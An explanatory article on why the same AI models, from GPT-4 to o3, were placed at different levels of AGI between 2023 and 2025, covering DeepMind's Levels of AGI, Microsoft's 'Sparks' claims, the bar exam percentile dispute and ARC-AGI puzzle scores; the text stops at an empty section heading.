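# Why the same AI models were placed at different levels of AGI, 2023 to 2025

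## What does it mean to place an AI model at a level of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In 2023, a group at Microsoft described GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that March, as an early form of AGI. GPT-4 scored near zero on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests in which every task has a new rule to work out. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gave GPT-4 27% on a scale where 100% represents the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult.

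All three verdicts on GPT-4 can be right at once, because each was based on different tasks, a comparison with different people and a different way of combining the results. The term "AGI" is loose enough to cover all three.

The term "AGI" has been loosely defined from the start. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article about military technologies for systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed". According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically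 valuable work".

### Five choices behind any placement

Anyone who places an AI model at a level of AGI makes five choices, whether or not they state them. Judging whether a neighbour can cook involves the same five. The task battery is the list of dishes she must make, which could be four weekday dinners or could also include a wedding cake. The human reference group is the people she is compared with, such as students sharing a kitchen or working chefs. The pass mark, which could be "edible" or "as good as the median chef", determines whether each dish counts as a success. The aggregation rule combines the results for all the dishes into a single verdict. The test conditions are whether she may use a recipe, how long she has and whether she gets a second try. For an AI model, the conditions include the harness, which is the software around the model during a test and covers its tools,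 memory management and number of attempts.

Suppose the neighbour scores 9, 9, 8 and 1 out of 10 on four dishes, and the pass mark is 5. People can agree on these scores and still disagree about whether she can cook. She passes if they use her average, which is 6.75, or count the dishes she passed, which is three out of four, but she fails if they require her to pass every dish.

Public claims about AGI often leave out all five choices. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's newest model. Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so their claims can't be checked.

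### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed defining AGI by a scale instead of a single threshold, much as engineers have a scale for self-driving cars. Their paper, *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), reviewed nine existing definitions and was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024.

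One of the nine definitions came from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued that GPT-4 and competing models of mid-2023 were already AGIs. The models could talk about a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered general enough. Morris and colleagues agreed that the models were broad but did not accept that they were AGIs. In their view, a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet good enough at the tasks it covers.

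"Levels of AGI" rates a system on two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does on a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. Only non-physical tasks count, so a system doesn't need a robot body, but these include metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

| Level | Performance threshold | General systems at this level in the 2023 scheme | Narrow systems at this level |
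|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people doing small tasks online) | calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | none | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | none | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen |
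| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | none | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | none | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) |

To reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults, as Level 2 requires, a model must do at least as well as half of the adults who have the skill. Its English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. At Level 1, the comparison is with an unskilled human. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 therefore changes the comparison group as well as the pass mark, and is probably a bigger step than it looks in the table.

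A system earns a level by reaching the threshold on most tasks, so a high average is not enough. For example, a hypothetical system might outperform 99% of skilled adults on 45 out of 100 tasks, but only 20% of them on the other 55. Its average percentile would be about 56, but it would stay at Level 1 because it falls short of the 50th percentile on most tasks.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as Level 1, "Emerging AGI". They judged these models Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but still Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that depend on getting facts right. The Level 1 row of their table does not name GPT-4, but The Decoder's article *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind* explicitly placed it at that level. Morris and colleagues came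 close to doing the same when they classified Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI, which includes GPT-4 among its examples, as Emerging.

"Levels of AGI" reports no test behind its "Level 1" rating. It calls its placement of example systems approximate and says that an unambiguous classification would need a standardized benchmark. The rating is the considered opinion of eight researchers, which has some value as evidence but is different in kind from a test score.

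Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions of AGI on the scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to Level 1. Legg's corresponds to Level 2, which Morris and colleagues consider the best match for many earlier uses of the word. OpenAI's, which they read as a threshold of labour replacement, fits Level 4 better. These differences explain a good part of the disagreement, since two people can agree on every fact about GPT-4 and still be three levels apart on what would count as AGI.

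### The missing test battery

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, arguing that building one would be immensely complex and ought to involve many organisations and disciplines. That left open which tasks make up the generality criterion, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some, most obviously the metacognitive ones, are compulsory. If metacognitive tasks were compulsory, a system that can't learn new skills would not reach the level however well it did elsewhere. In an interview for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

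The paper doesn't specify what proportion of tasks a system must pass, and its statements about it differ. For the 2023 rating, "most" tasks are enough, and a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark can claim the level for practical purposes. Yet the authors expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably short of 100%, since individual people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. The same system could reach a level under a 51% threshold but not under a 90% one.

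"Levels of AGI" adds an even stricter rule for showing that a system is not an AGI at some level. It is enough to identify tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Taken literally, this lets a critic with a few well-chosen puzzles deny a level that a more lenient examiner, using a broad set of tests, would award, even though both are following the paper.

Test conditions are also unsettled, including whether the people in the comparison should have tools. Morris and colleagues would decide this task by task. For a self-driving car, they suggest that the useful comparison may be a driver with modern safety aids, since the car would replace that driver.

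### Jagged profiles

The examiner's choice of tasks matters largely because the same model can be very strong in some abilities and very weak in others, which researchers call a jagged profile. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar unevenness in machines, which could excel at hard reasoning but fail at perception that comes easily to people. The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that whether AI could automate a task did not follow from how difficult the task seemed to people.

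Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure this. For each task they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, so that

z = (model score − human average) / human standard deviation,

with extreme values cut off at a limit such as 3 in either direction. People are uneven too, so the human average serves as the smooth line, and a model is jagged only in so far as its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours.

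The worked example uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. The model scored 13.20, a z-score of 1.99, which puts it in roughly the top 3% of a strong field. On the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02, which puts it in roughly the bottom 16%. An examiner might therefore rate the model an expert or well below the ordinary person, depending on which of the two tests they used.

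A model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of its z-scores, here 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro has z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, which lower the index to 0.91 and indicate a smoother profile. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores, so little can be concluded from the trend, and the authors present it only to illustrate the method.

In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues say that a jagged model's level depends on its floor, the general baseline above which its spikes rise. This may not be the same as the 2023 rule. A system can clear the threshold on most tasks and still do very badly on others, so a reader who takes "floor" to mean the weakest result will place it lower than a reader who goes by the majority of tasks.

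### What DeepMind has published since

DeepMind has made some progress towards a test battery. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues divided cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning), and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. For each faculty, an examiner would give the system and a group of people the same private tasks under the same conditions, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

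Burnell and colleagues use a stricter aggregation rule than the 2023 scheme. They count a score below the human median in even one faculty as a significant weakness, and hold that a system that lags in one faculty cannot match human generality. But their reference group is easier to beat on specialist skills, because it is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 scheme would compare a model's programming only with people who can program. Burnell and colleagues don't tie their profiles to the 2023 scheme's numbered levels, so there is no official conversion between the two.

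They also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and companies often don't disclose its parts. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it. A system that can search the web during a test of historical knowledge is showing its ability to search rather than its knowledge of history. The jaggedness paper, from the same laboratory two months earlier, instead compares the model without tools to unaided people.

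The framework was published before the tests needed to apply it existed. Burnell and colleagues drew profiles for three hypothetical systems but no real ones, and they judged existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To fill such gaps, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes and results promised for 1 June 2026. It is unclear whether the contest produced a finished set of tests.

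DeepMind does not appear to have formally placed any later model on the scale. Its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), focuses on preparing for Level 4 systems and does not rate any existing system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) extends the "Emerging" label to systems from about 2024, again without testing them.

The closest thing to an update is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report on what might follow AGI. It uses "AGI" to mean Level 2 and describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". This implies that the models of 2026 are still at Level 1, the same level as Llama 2. If so, the scale is too coarse to show most of what changed between them. Legg and two colleagues also suggested that AGI was still ahead when they wrote "As we near AGI"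 to introduce the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. The institute launched in September 2026, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

### The models in dispute

Most of the verdicts of 2023 to 2025 fell on a handful of models, all but one of them from OpenAI.

| Model | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | The large language model that set off the argument |
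| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Successor that handles text, images and sound in one model |
| o3 (preview) | December 2024 | A reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers; OpenAI showed its results without releasing it |
| o3 (released) | April 2025 | The public version, a different model from the preview despite the shared name |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | A system that sends each request to a fast model or a reasoning model |
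| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Anthropic's strongest public model that summer, built for coding and long multi-step work |

The models of 2026 are well beyond all of these. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests. In this version of the puzzles, a system must explore an unfamiliar environment without instructions. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent feats includes translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, with draft patches.

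## Why did GPT-4 look like an early AGI to Microsoft's researchers in 2023?

Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so some of its researchers got to use GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. One of them was Sébastien Bubeck, who led the machine learning foundations group at Microsoft Research. In March 2023, he and his colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) calls the title controversial, but the claim behind it was fairly careful. They wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

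Bubeck and his colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. It describes a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The researchers chose their own tasks, writing prompts by hand in fields such as mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and mostly judged the answers themselves. They had no rule for combining the results into a verdict.

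### A unicorn, nine eggs and a job interview

In the best-known test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn. He had already given it mathematical puzzles and poems to analyse, but he kept wondering whether the answers were somewhere on the internet, he recalled on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). He asked for the unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers, so the model had to write code that put each shape in the right place. The drawing was crude, but it had a head, a horn, legs and a tail. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had posted a unicorn in TikZ online, and he took the drawing as a sign that GPT-4 had the concept of a unicorn.

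Bubeck and his colleagues then tried a harder version. They rewrote much of the code, deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore the unicorn. GPT-4 had to find the head in unfamiliar code and work out where the horn should go and at what angle. It succeeded, according to *A test of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 article in Nature. Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems", but GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning on the cognitive test battery of 2025. Although it is only one example, the second test is better evidence than the first, because the researchers had only just written the altered code and GPT-4 could not have seen it before.

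The researchers also asked GPT-4 for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They wanted to know whether a model trained on text understood how physical objects behave, so they chose a combination that nobody was likely to have written about. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on top, so that the eggs would share its weight.

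They also gave GPT-4 mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. It passed all of them, and on the Amazon interview it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it. The interviews were designed for people, who can generally remember what they did the day before, and so didn't test for that ability, which GPT-4 lacked.

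### What GPT-4 could not do

In Bubeck's favourite example of a failure, he gave GPT-4 a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asked it to change one digit so that the total changed in a particular way. The total here is 588. To raise it to 609, for instance, you need another 21, which is three more sevens, so the 3 has to become a 6. A person can try a few digits before answering, but GPT-4 picked one more or less at random and gave it as the solution, incorrectly.

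Bubeck blamed the way GPT-4 produces text. It predicts each word from the words before it, so it cannot test a plan before following it. Any mistake becomes part of the text it is continuing, and GPT-4 tended to produce more text justifying it. The puzzle requires intermediate steps like those that reasoning models such as o3 later took.

GPT-4 also failed in other ways. It could solve some Olympiad-level mathematics problems, yet it sometimes made mistakes when adding two numbers. It gave gate C2 as the location of the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, when the right answer was B3. There was no easy way to teach it anything new, and it started every session with no memory of the last one, so a programmer who explained a new software tool to it one day had to explain it again the next.

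Planning and learning from experience are both on the psychologists' list, so by the definition Bubeck and his colleagues had chosen, GPT-4 lacked at least two of the abilities that make up intelligence. The word "incomplete" was an important part of their claim. On the podcast, Bubeck accepted a distinction between "lowercase" AGI, which GPT-4 had reached, and "uppercase" AGI, which would also need memory and the ability to learn. Anyone who meant the uppercase kind could have agreed with Microsoft's researchers that GPT-4 had not reached it.

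### Could anyone check the claim?

Bubeck didn't rely on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers normally use to compare models, because outsiders didn't know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on and the training data might have included the questions. Google's BIG-bench, a large suite of tests, contains a code that researchers can use to check whether a model was trained on its files, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck inferred that GPT-4 had been trained on all of BIG-bench, but this only shows that the training data included some text with the code in it.

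He also thought the existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and missed much of what was new about it, such as its ability to hold a discussion or use a tool. If a benchmark scores a model's film review by comparing it with one by a human writer, there is no good way to reward a review that is different and better.

These are good reasons to distrust the benchmarks of 2023, but they are a weaker defence of the researchers' own method. Bubeck and his colleagues wrote the questions, judged most of the answers and chose which ones to publish, so a reader can't tell how many dull examples came before a striking one. Other researchers also couldn't rerun the tests on the same model, because it was an early version that OpenAI did not release.

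Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objected in Communications of the ACM that nobody could seriously test the paper's core claim without access to the training data. He also passed on a report from his colleague Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun training on users' experiments, in which case a question that was new in March might not be new in April. If the secrecy of the training data is a reason to throw out GPT-4's benchmark scores, as Bubeck argued, it is also a reason for some doubt about a unicorn that he was "pretty sure" wasn't online.

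### Familiar tasks with the rules changed

One way around the problem is to change a rule in a task that a model does well. Someone who understands addition can add in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. There, 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. Carrying works the same way, but remembering the answer to an ordinary sum doesn't help.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 pairs of tasks on this principle and gave them to four models, including the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March. They checked separately whether each model had understood the changed rule. For base 9, for example, they asked for the number that comes after a given one, and GPT-4 answered correctly 90% of the time.

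GPT-4 scored 100% on two-digit addition in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. The other three models were also close to perfect in base 10, but all scored below 7% in base 9. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its base-9 score to 38.6%. The table gives its results on six of the tasks with that instruction.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Check that GPT-4 understood the change |
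|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a Python program returns | lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Logical deduction | premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | one rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
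| Drawing an object in code | object upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |

The chess result is the worst of these, since guessing would have given 50%. GPT-4's performance fell much less in logic. The drawing task came closest to retesting Bubeck's unicorn. GPT-4 often ignored the instruction to flip or rotate the object, or drew something much cruder. It struggled to draw some objects, including the unicorn, in any position but upright.

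GPT-4 should have failed the altered tasks almost completely if it had only been reciting, and its scores in the two columns should have been about equal if it had learned general methods. Most of the results lie in between, and Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist on a continuum. They also found signs that GPT-4 relied on memory, because some changes lowered its scores more than others. For example, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses.

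Two points count in GPT-4's favor. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its base-9 score rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. They stressed that this was still below its 99.9% in base 10, and that the gains were levelling off. But a model that improves this much from 16 examples has learned something quickly, and learning quickly is also on the psychologists' list. Some of the altered tasks may also be harder in themselves. A musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key might first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

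Wu and colleagues did not give the altered tasks to people. They suspected that people would also do worse under time pressure but would cope if they had time to think and revise. That seems likely, but it is a guess, and without human results we can't tell from the study whether GPT-4 was less general than a person. Bubeck said on the podcast that people are also far from universal, and that a small change in their surroundings can confuse them for a week.

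The argument over altered tasks continued. Webb and colleagues (2025) describe a dispute about letter-string puzzles, in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this as proof that the models were retrieving something close to their training data, while others doubted that it showed this.

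### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

The general public probably found the exam results more persuasive than the unicorn. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed with a score in the top 10% of candidates on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which most prospective lawyers in many US states have to take. The researchers who ran the simulation, including law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, also put the score near the 90th percentile, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

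In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find out where the 90th percentile figure came from. OpenAI documented in its technical report how it calculated most of its exam percentiles, but not this one, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The figure matches an unofficial conversion based on the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In 2021, 426 of the 710 February candidates in Illinois were repeating it.

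Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and changed only the people he compared it with.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

He estimated the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, and his abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for those who passed. Even so, GPT-4's rank depends heavily on which people it is compared with. On Google DeepMind's scale, the same 298 points would make it an Expert at this one task among February candidates, but just short of Competent among people qualified to practise law.

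The essay score is also less certain than the multiple-choice score, which Martínez was able to reproduce. Katz and his colleagues graded the essays by comparing them with sample answers from successful candidates. They didn't report using an official marking scheme or having trained as bar examiners, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. If they were too generous by nine points, GPT-4's essays would fall below the 5th percentile of those who passed. Katz and his colleagues reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez accepts that GPT-4 probably passed, because it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark of 270 and the essay scores would have to be badly wrong for it to have failed.

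The prompt also affected GPT-4's score. When Martínez just asked it to answer each multiple-choice question, it got 70.9% right. With a carefully formatted prompt that included sample questions and answers, it got 79.5%. That moved it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who had passed.

GPT-4's other exam results were very uneven. On two English exams for American high school students, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles in literature and between the 14th and 44th in language. On the writing section of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, it scored around the 54th. It ranked no higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on any of these tests, whereas OpenAI reported a gain of 80 percentile points on the bar exam.

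### The claim that AGI had already arrived

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research there who had moved to Stanford, went further than Microsoft's researchers. They argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that current models already had the most important parts of AGI, and that in a few decades people would recognise them as the first true examples.

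Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards and had very little memory, but unlike earlier machines it could run any kind of program, and every later improvement was a matter of degree. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig saw a similar break between Deep Blue, which only played chess, and a language model, which will attempt tasks its designers never thought of. Their example was a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. Because a user can describe a new task in the prompt, the range of tasks extends from those in the training data to anything a person can put into words.

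Microsoft's researchers did not base their case on exams. When a person passes a law exam, they wrote, we assume that she can also do many related things the exam didn't test. We can't assume this of a model whose training was tuned to that type of question, and the models of 2023 were not qualified lawyers or doctors. The researchers also openly acknowledged that GPT-4 invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. But in their view, a system with no flaws, including the flaws that people have, would be a superintelligence, which is a different standard from AGI.

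Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view has some merit, and so does the objection from Morris and colleagues at DeepMind that breadth without reliable performance is not enough. ENIAC still counts as a general-purpose computer, even though later computers were more reliable. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also claimed that the models could "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided the task can be set in ordinary language and scored. They never said how well a model must perform to be competent. If it must match the median skilled adult, as on DeepMind's scale, then DeepMind's researchers thought the models fell short on most tasks in September 2023. If the bar is lower, the two sides may have agreed about what the models could do and disagreed only about whether that was enough for AGI.

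Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that people resisted the AGI label for four reasons: doubts about the tests, loyalty to other theories of intelligence, a wish to keep something special for humans, and worry about the economic consequences. They were especially impatient with critics who said a system must work in a certain way, such as by manipulating explicit symbols, to count as intelligent. They argued that how a system works shouldn't matter if it passes a well-made test, and that people should improve a test that proves inadequate.

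Marcus, one of the critics they had in mind, replied within days. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) compared their claim to a hope from the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. His definition of AGI requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. He had also proposed five tests for it: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. These are much harder than holding a conversation on any topic. But Morris and colleagues pointed out that passing all five might not show that a system is an AGI, although failing some of them might show that it isn't.

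### The same argument in 2025 and 2026

Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. In his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* he treats intelligence as a form of prediction that doesn't depend on what the predictor is made of. According to an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he considers language models "the real thing", not an imitation.

The claim reached a wider scientific readership in February 2026, when Nature published a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The subtitle answered the question: "The evidence is clear". Nature had invited the comment, which followed about a year of discussion between four academics from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, as Johnson reported for the University of California. They argued that once we clear up some confusions, make fair comparisons and stop favouring our own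 species, today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", in the words quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

Their case concerned models several generations newer than GPT-4, so it could be right even if the claims of 2023 were premature. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus made the familiar objection that much of the argument rests on benchmark results, and a benchmark measures a specific ability under controlled conditions. He argued that doing well on many benchmarks doesn't amount to general intelligence, because the original idea of AGI was about generality.

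Another objection is that the comparison with people is unfair. We judge people's intelligence by what they do because we don't fully know how their minds work, whereas engineers designed language models to predict text and know at least the principle on which they operate. Morris and colleagues would not withhold a level for this reason, since they define AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it. But how a model arrives at its answers still affects what a test result means. A bar exam score is good evidence of a person's wider abilities because we know roughly what people have to learn to get it, but nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in GPT-4's training data.

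## Why did puzzle tests of new reasoning score GPT-4 near zero and o3 near human level?

Memorised answers are little help with a puzzle whose rule nobody has used before. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a test of such puzzles in 2019. GPT-4 scored close to zero on it. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

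Chollet's test is based on a distinction between intelligence and skill, which is how well a system performs a task. Chollet (2019) pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can raise a system's skill to any level by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. Skill at chess or a pass in a law exam is therefore good evidence of wider ability in a person but not in a machine.

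Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at tasks it didn't know in advance. What it already knows are its priors. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the new situations in a task differ from the ones the system practised on. In simplified form, a system that reaches the required level of skill at a task earns

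credit = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in scope. If two people with the same background reach the same standard at a new card game, one after five hands and the other after fifty, the first has shown more intelligence.

Chollet didn't claim this was the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary written as a dialogue, is favorable to the definition but expresses doubt that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to it.

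A fair comparison between a person and a machine requires them to start with similar knowledge. Chollet therefore designed his puzzles to require only knowledge that developmental psychologists think people are born with or learn very early: objects hold together and persist, agents pursue goals, small numbers can be added and compared, and shapes have positions and symmetries. The puzzles involve no language or other facts about the world. He made 1,000 of them, kept 200 private, and called the collection the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1.

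Chollet advised against giving such a test to a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Taken literally, this excludes language models, whose training on a large part of the internet gives them far more prior knowledge. That extra knowledge should have helped GPT-4, which makes its failure more striking, but it also makes o3's success harder to interpret.

### One puzzle, from examples to answer

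An ARC puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce its partner. The puzzle below is made up, but it uses the rule that the programmer Simon Willison gave in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* for a real puzzle that the o3 preview failed.

The first example is an eight-by-eight black grid with a blue cell at each end of row 3. A three-by-three red square covers the middle of rows 2 to 4, and a smaller red rectangle is in rows 6 and 7. In the output, a blue line joins the two blue cells, the square has turned blue, and the rectangle is still red.

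Several rules fit the first example. The shape that turns blue could be the upper one, the larger one, or the one the line crosses. In the second example, the blue cells are at the top and bottom of column 6. The line between them crosses a small rectangle near the bottom, which turns blue, and misses a larger one at the top left, which stays red. Of the three rules, only the last fits both examples.

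The test grid has three red rectangles, a blue cell at each end of row 2, and a blue cell at each end of column 7. Neither example had two lines, so the solver has to see that the rule applies twice. The line along row 2 crosses the top-left rectangle, the line down column 7 crosses the lower-right one, and neither touches the lower-left one. The correct answer shows both lines, two blue rectangles and one red one. The solver gets credit only if all 64 cells are right.

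### How the o3 preview scored 75.7% and 87.5%

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, GPT-4 scored near 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the tests. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better, probably solving around a third of the puzzles. The Decoder put its score about 20 points below that of the released o3, whose best official score was 53%.

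ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on 400 public puzzles and 100 semi-private ones. It hasn't published the semi-private puzzles, but some could leak because they pass through the servers of the companies whose models take the test. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model both with 6 samples per puzzle and with 1,024.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
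| Score on the 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Text generated for the semi-private puzzles | 33.5 million tokens | 5.7 billion tokens |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle, as revised in December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

In both runs, the model used about 56,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. In the more expensive run, it made about 170 times as many attempts and scored 12 points higher.

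The costs are estimates because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize used the prices of other models, switching to o1-pro's in March 2025 and to o3-pro's, $80 per million tokens, in December 2025. It seems not to have updated one figure in December. The cost of the 6-sample run on the public puzzles was $6,677 in the version Willison read in 2024 and is now listed as $66,772, but 111 million tokens at o3-pro's price would cost about $8,900.

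Even the cheaper run cost more per puzzle than a person, whom ARC Prize paid roughly $5. This matters because the puzzles are meant to test efficiency. Chollet defines efficiency in terms of how much experience a system needs, and ARC Prize calls cost an initial proxy for it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports gaps in cost efficiency of more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy.

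Whether o3 was "near human level" depends on which humans it is compared with. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who took the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, clearly above the o3 preview's higher score of 87.5%. But both of the preview's scores beat 64.2%, the human average that DeepMind's researchers used to measure jaggedness. The groups worked on different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the o3 preview was better at ARC-AGI-1 than the average person and worse than someone who is good at it.

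### The preview and the public o3

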